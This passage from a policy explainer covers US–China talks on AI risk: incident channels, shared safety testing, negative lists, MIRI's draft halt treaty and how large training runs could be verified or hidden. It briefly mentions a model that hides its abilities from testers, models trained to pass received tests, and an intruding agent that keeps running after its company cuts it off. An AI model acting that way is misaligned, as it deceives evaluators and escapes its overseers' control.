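6. Beijing replies. It could accept the explanation, ask for the company's logs, or treat the intrusion as an attack. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that word should reach both leaders quickly if an incident affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. Undecided: whether a hospital is that critical, and whether Beijing owes any reply at all.

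Washington could make its explanation more believable by announcing the minute at which the company will cut the agent off. If the intrusion stops then, Beijing will know it was talking to people who could end the attack and wanted to, though this wouldn't prove the attack was an accident. If the intrusion continues, both governments will know that the agent is running somewhere else.

Most of these gaps are administrative, and some fear of a misunderstanding would be enough reason for officials to fill them, even if they don't believe that AI might cause a catastrophe.

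### Safety in parallel

Sheehan proposes "AI safety in parallel". Each government would adopt safeguards because they serve its own interests, whatever the other does, and the two would talk to help each other improve their safeguards. China could learn from American research on how to test models, and the United States could learn from China's registration and testing of models, which in Sheehan's view did not dramatically slow innovation.

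Neither government promises anything, so neither can break a promise, but officials can still exaggerate. Sheehan thinks their counterparts would often notice. An American who hears that China takes a risk "very seriously" can ask how its testers would catch a model that hides its abilities, and a vague answer would be informative. These conversations build each side's confidence that the other understands the danger, without requiring either to trust the other's intentions.

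Safety in parallel does least about the decision that matters most for loss of control, which is whether to build the next system at all. A government will adopt a safeguard alone if it gives up little by doing so or if the safeguard mainly protects its own citizens, as tests for pathogen design do, but in a race it has little reason to delay its next model alone. Sheehan concedes that his approach "might well prove insufficient", depending on how the technology develops.

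### Exchanging tests, and who would do it

Bessent expects the US and Chinese governments to exchange testing methods, which each could have kept to itself. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), the exchange should also cover ways of "keeping human judgment firmly in command" of AI. Xiao wants a joint technical working group that meets regularly, and safe venues, perhaps in third countries, where scientists can disagree openly.

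Some tests also help people build the ability they measure, so Sheehan's rule of thumb is to share what improves safety much more than capability. If a technique made models 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to use it. Nobody can calculate such percentages in advance, so specialists would have to judge case by case.

A government could cheat by handing over old tests and keeping the good ones. Its developers could also train their models to pass the tests they receive, which would make the models look safer than they are. American testers can catch this more easily because they can download many Chinese models and examine them without permission, while Chinese testers can't download Claude or GPT-6. Asia Society reports that Chinese researchers say they need access to a system to assess it properly, and that people in Washington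 can easily take this as pressure to hand over sensitive technology.

The Asia Society analysts think the split between expertise and authority in both governments is a more basic obstacle. A deal would need an office that can test models, weigh military and economic interests, negotiate abroad and get decisions from top leaders, and neither government has one. If the presidents endorse talks without such an office, they expect the talks to open a channel that nobody can turn into lasting cooperation.

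Recent events in Washington support them. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new head four days after he started because he had worked for Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations for the time being. An executive order that month encouraged but did not require companies to give the government up to 30 days with a new model before release. The scheme's main test, which measures cyber abilities, is secret, so CAISI can hardly exchange it with Beijing. CAISI has no obvious partner there either, because CnAISDA doesn't test models itself.

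However, governments often build the institutions after they agree. The ABM Treaty of 1972 provided for the commission in which American and Soviet officials later argued about compliance. The Asia Society analysts hope the dialogue will force China to concentrate its testing in fewer, stronger organisations. The offices may also be missing because governments give the issue low priority. If Trump and Xi were worried enough, each could name a lead agency quickly, though training its staff would take longer. The analysts expect the whole process to take at least one to two years.

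### Prohibitions without inspectors

The two governments could also promise never to do certain things with AI. They have already made one such promise, on nuclear weapons, and have a spoken understanding about military AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua's account of the same meeting, in which Xi said the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". Xi's statement expresses a shared aim but doesn't prohibit anything specific.

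Xiao suggests a more precise agreement, with voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber activities that use AI and agreed categories of infrastructure to protect. The two governments might promise, for example, never to send autonomous agents into each other's hospitals or power grids. Signing would reveal almost nothing about whether a government would comply. A government that cheated would keep a weapon for wartime, and its rival might find out only when it was attacked.

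A 2015 agreement on hacking shows why a promise should not depend on proving intent. Xi and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for its companies' commercial advantage. Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable. To prove a violation, one country had to show what the other intended, and neither trusted the other to judge. A ban on entering hospital networks would be easier to check because investigators would only have to establish who did it, although that is also hard.

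Bans on uses of AI are also easier to negotiate than bans on AI capabilities. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026) that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap".

### Putting loss of control on the agenda

The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank close to the Democratic Party, thinks the governments should discuss slowing AI development even though it is the hardest subject. Its *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published shortly before the September round, advised the Americans to open with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack, let the Chinese ask questions, and then ask whether Beijing would consider ways to slow development in response to a real threat.

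The argument relies on the Chinese Communist Party's self-interest. A rogue AI that caused chaos across China could threaten the party's rule, and the party probably thinks it has its own companies under control. It therefore has most to fear from an American company that rushes to release a model, and has good reason to ask what the US government is doing about that.

The think tank also found an opening in a post by China's state broadcaster before the talks. The post asked for a distinction between "a genuine security threat" and mere technological competition, and for proof that any rules would bind American companies too. The think tank proposed five results:

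- an "AI red phone" for urgent warnings;
- a shared definition of a genuine security threat;
- a working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting;
- a joint declaration that both countries should publish research on aligning and controlling AI;
- a statement by both presidents about loss of control.

The governments have since agreed on something like the red phone and planned another meeting. They haven't announced a definition, a working group on pacing or a joint statement on loss of control.

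Bessent stated the main objection on 8 September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The think tank replies that, if so, Chinese cooperation might change the American position. But a briefing would probably not persuade the Chinese experts who rejected a slowdown in December, since they already accept the danger.

The proposal on research is more promising, because the United States could carry it out alone. If Chinese developers used American methods to keep their models under control, Americans would be safer too. But the same methods can make a model more useful to customers, so companies may be less willing to give them away than the think tank assumes.

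### What thirteen experts thought

Kimmel asked two groups of experts which subjects the governments should discuss, and published the results in ChinaTalk shortly before the September summit. Seven were former American officials who had taken part in official talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The other six were involved in unofficial talks on AI safety. They rated twelve topics from 1 to 5 for feasibility and value. Feasibility was the chance that official talks could make meaningful progress despite all the ways such talks fail. Value was how much the topic matters for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

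Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials rated it more than 50 percent feasible on only two topics, nuclear risk and the use of new AI models to find and close security holes in open-source software. The people from unofficial talks were more optimistic on nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent.

When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, four topics led:

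- the danger that AI models help people make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
- biosecurity controls on models;
- risks from non-state actors;
- nuclear risk.

The first three concern threats from third parties, where the two governments want much the same thing. None of the four is about losing control of AI.

The poll is small, and Kimmel found the participants through professional connections and referrals. In a group of seven, one person changing a rating by two points moves the average by almost 0.3. Nobody in the first group negotiated for China, either. Still, the difference between the groups is believable. Former officials have watched many talks fail, while people who join unofficial dialogues presumably expect talking to help. The officials are probably better judges of feasibility, and the dialogue participants may know more about which AI risks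 are serious.

### A draft agreement to stop

The most demanding proposal is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt, possibly for decades. It measures a training run by the total number of calculations, or operations, that the chips perform.

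| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The coalition's authorities must approve and monitor it |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

The treaty's upper limit on training is low enough that nobody could train a new model on the scale of DeepSeek's R1 of January 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could go on using existing models. Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The treaty would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes cheating easier. A council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its only members at first.

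Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposal the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspectors might leak secrets, and a government could abuse its power to track researchers. They also say that the political will for an agreement doesn't exist, and suggest working towards one in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building. Beijing might welcome the end of the American lead but dislike the rest of the proposal, since it prefers to handle AI governance through the United Nations and would have to let inspectors into its data centres.

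The strongest objection to the treaty is that it depends on policing ideas. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explains that if governments control only computing power, AI will still improve through better data and algorithms. Scher and colleagues would therefore have governments interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence agencies. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so monitoring them is conceivable. But a researcher can have an idea without equipment, and companies are already using AI systems for parts of AI research. Inspectors can't interview those systems in the same way.

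A government would accept all this only if it thought the danger was extreme and believed its rival thought so too, and neither government is close to that.

### What outsiders can see of a large training run

Any limit on development depends on whether one country can detect a large training run in another. A run of 10²⁶ operations would be a hundred times MIRI's upper limit. In practice, an H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly 40 percent of its theoretical maximum, so the run would take about 2.9 million chip-days. Finishing it in 100 days would require about 29,000 chips.

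Those chips cost about $900 million at the price Scher and colleagues give. With servers and cooling, they draw roughly 40 megawatts, about as much as 30,000 American homes. Satellites can photograph the building and measure its heat. The power company and the few firms that supply advanced chips also know about it. A government could hide such a site from the public, but hiding it from another government's intelligence agencies would be much harder.

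Outsiders can't see whether the chips in a data centre are training a new model or answering customers' questions with an old one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper by researchers mostly at RAND, says inspectors would have to check both that declared work is what its owner says it is and that nobody is doing undeclared work, in either known or hidden data centres.

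One method covers both tasks in a known data centre. The owner declares which programs and data it used. Inspectors rerun parts of the work on computers that both countries trust and compare the results. They also use power meters to estimate the chips' total work. Suppose the owner of the 29,000 chips can account for only 2 million of the 2.9 million chip-days. The remaining 900,000 chip-days would be enough for a secret run of about 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

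Baker and colleagues describe this as one of six largely independent layers of verification. Two others are technical: security features inside the chips, and devices that tap the data passing between them. The remaining three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and espionage. If each layer had a 50 percent chance of missing a violation, and the layers were fully independent, all six would miss it less than 2 percent of the time. The true figure would be higher, because a government that can silence whistleblowers can probably also coach staff for interviews.

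The layers that rely on people could start soon, but nobody knows how well they'd work against a determined state. Engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test much of the technology for the other layers, and Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around it for now. Beijing would also be unlikely to rely on monitoring features in American-designed chips, and Washington would feel the same about Huawei's.

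### Why the check gets weaker

Better algorithms reduce the number of chips a country has to hide. According to Scher and colleagues, the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has historically fallen by two-thirds each year. If that continues, a training run that takes 29,000 chips today would take about 360 in four years, few enough to fit in an ordinary office building. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing required by a factor of about seven.

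A country that wanted to cheat could also spread its chips across several sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this to criminals splitting a large bank deposit into small ones. In theory, the developers of BLOOM, an open model trained with 5.8 × 10²³ operations, could have disguised the work as 58 separate runs of 10²² operations each. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that a state could spread one run over several innocent-looking data centres, or disguise training as ordinary use.

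MIRI's 16-chip limit is meant to make this difficult. At the speed assumed above, 16 H100s would need about 18 days to reach 10²² operations, five years to reach 10²⁴ and almost 500 years to reach 10²⁶. About 250 such sites working together could reach 10²⁶ in two years if they lost no time exchanging data, but they would lose a lot because ordinary internet connections are thousands of times slower than the links inside a data centre.

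*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) models a run under these conditions, with authorities monitoring internet traffic, power and water use, satellite images and heat, and inspecting suspicious buildings. The sixteen chips at each site use about as much power as a few electric car chargers, so satellites would help little. Anyone cheating would still have to obtain 4,000 chips without leaving a record and keep the staff of 250 sites quiet, so chip registers and whistleblowers would matter more than satellites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that if distributed training keeps improving, large runs could become hard to detect within a decade.

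The check does not cover models that companies have already released. Nobody can recall Kimi K3 from everyone who has downloaded it, and a limit on new training would not reduce its hacking ability. Governments would have to monitor how people use such models, which is harder. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes networks that split a single request among computers in different places. Many small installations could together do as much work as a large data centre, though each would be too small to notice. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty has to come before anyone trains a model that is dangerous merely to run, because the controls would otherwise have to be much more intrusive.

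Verification is therefore easiest now, while neither government wants it. Concern could rise suddenly, as it did after the Cuban missile crisis, which Baker and colleagues cite as evidence that a frightening event can make rivals cooperate quickly, but verification technology can't be developed as quickly. They recommend preparing in advance by funding research, running pilot projects and paying experts to try to defeat the methods. American and Chinese engineers could start with a few dozen older chips in a third country such as Singapore and see whether one team can hide a training run from the other. Neither government would have to slow down or admit inspectors to its own data centres, so the test would require little more concern than both have already shown.
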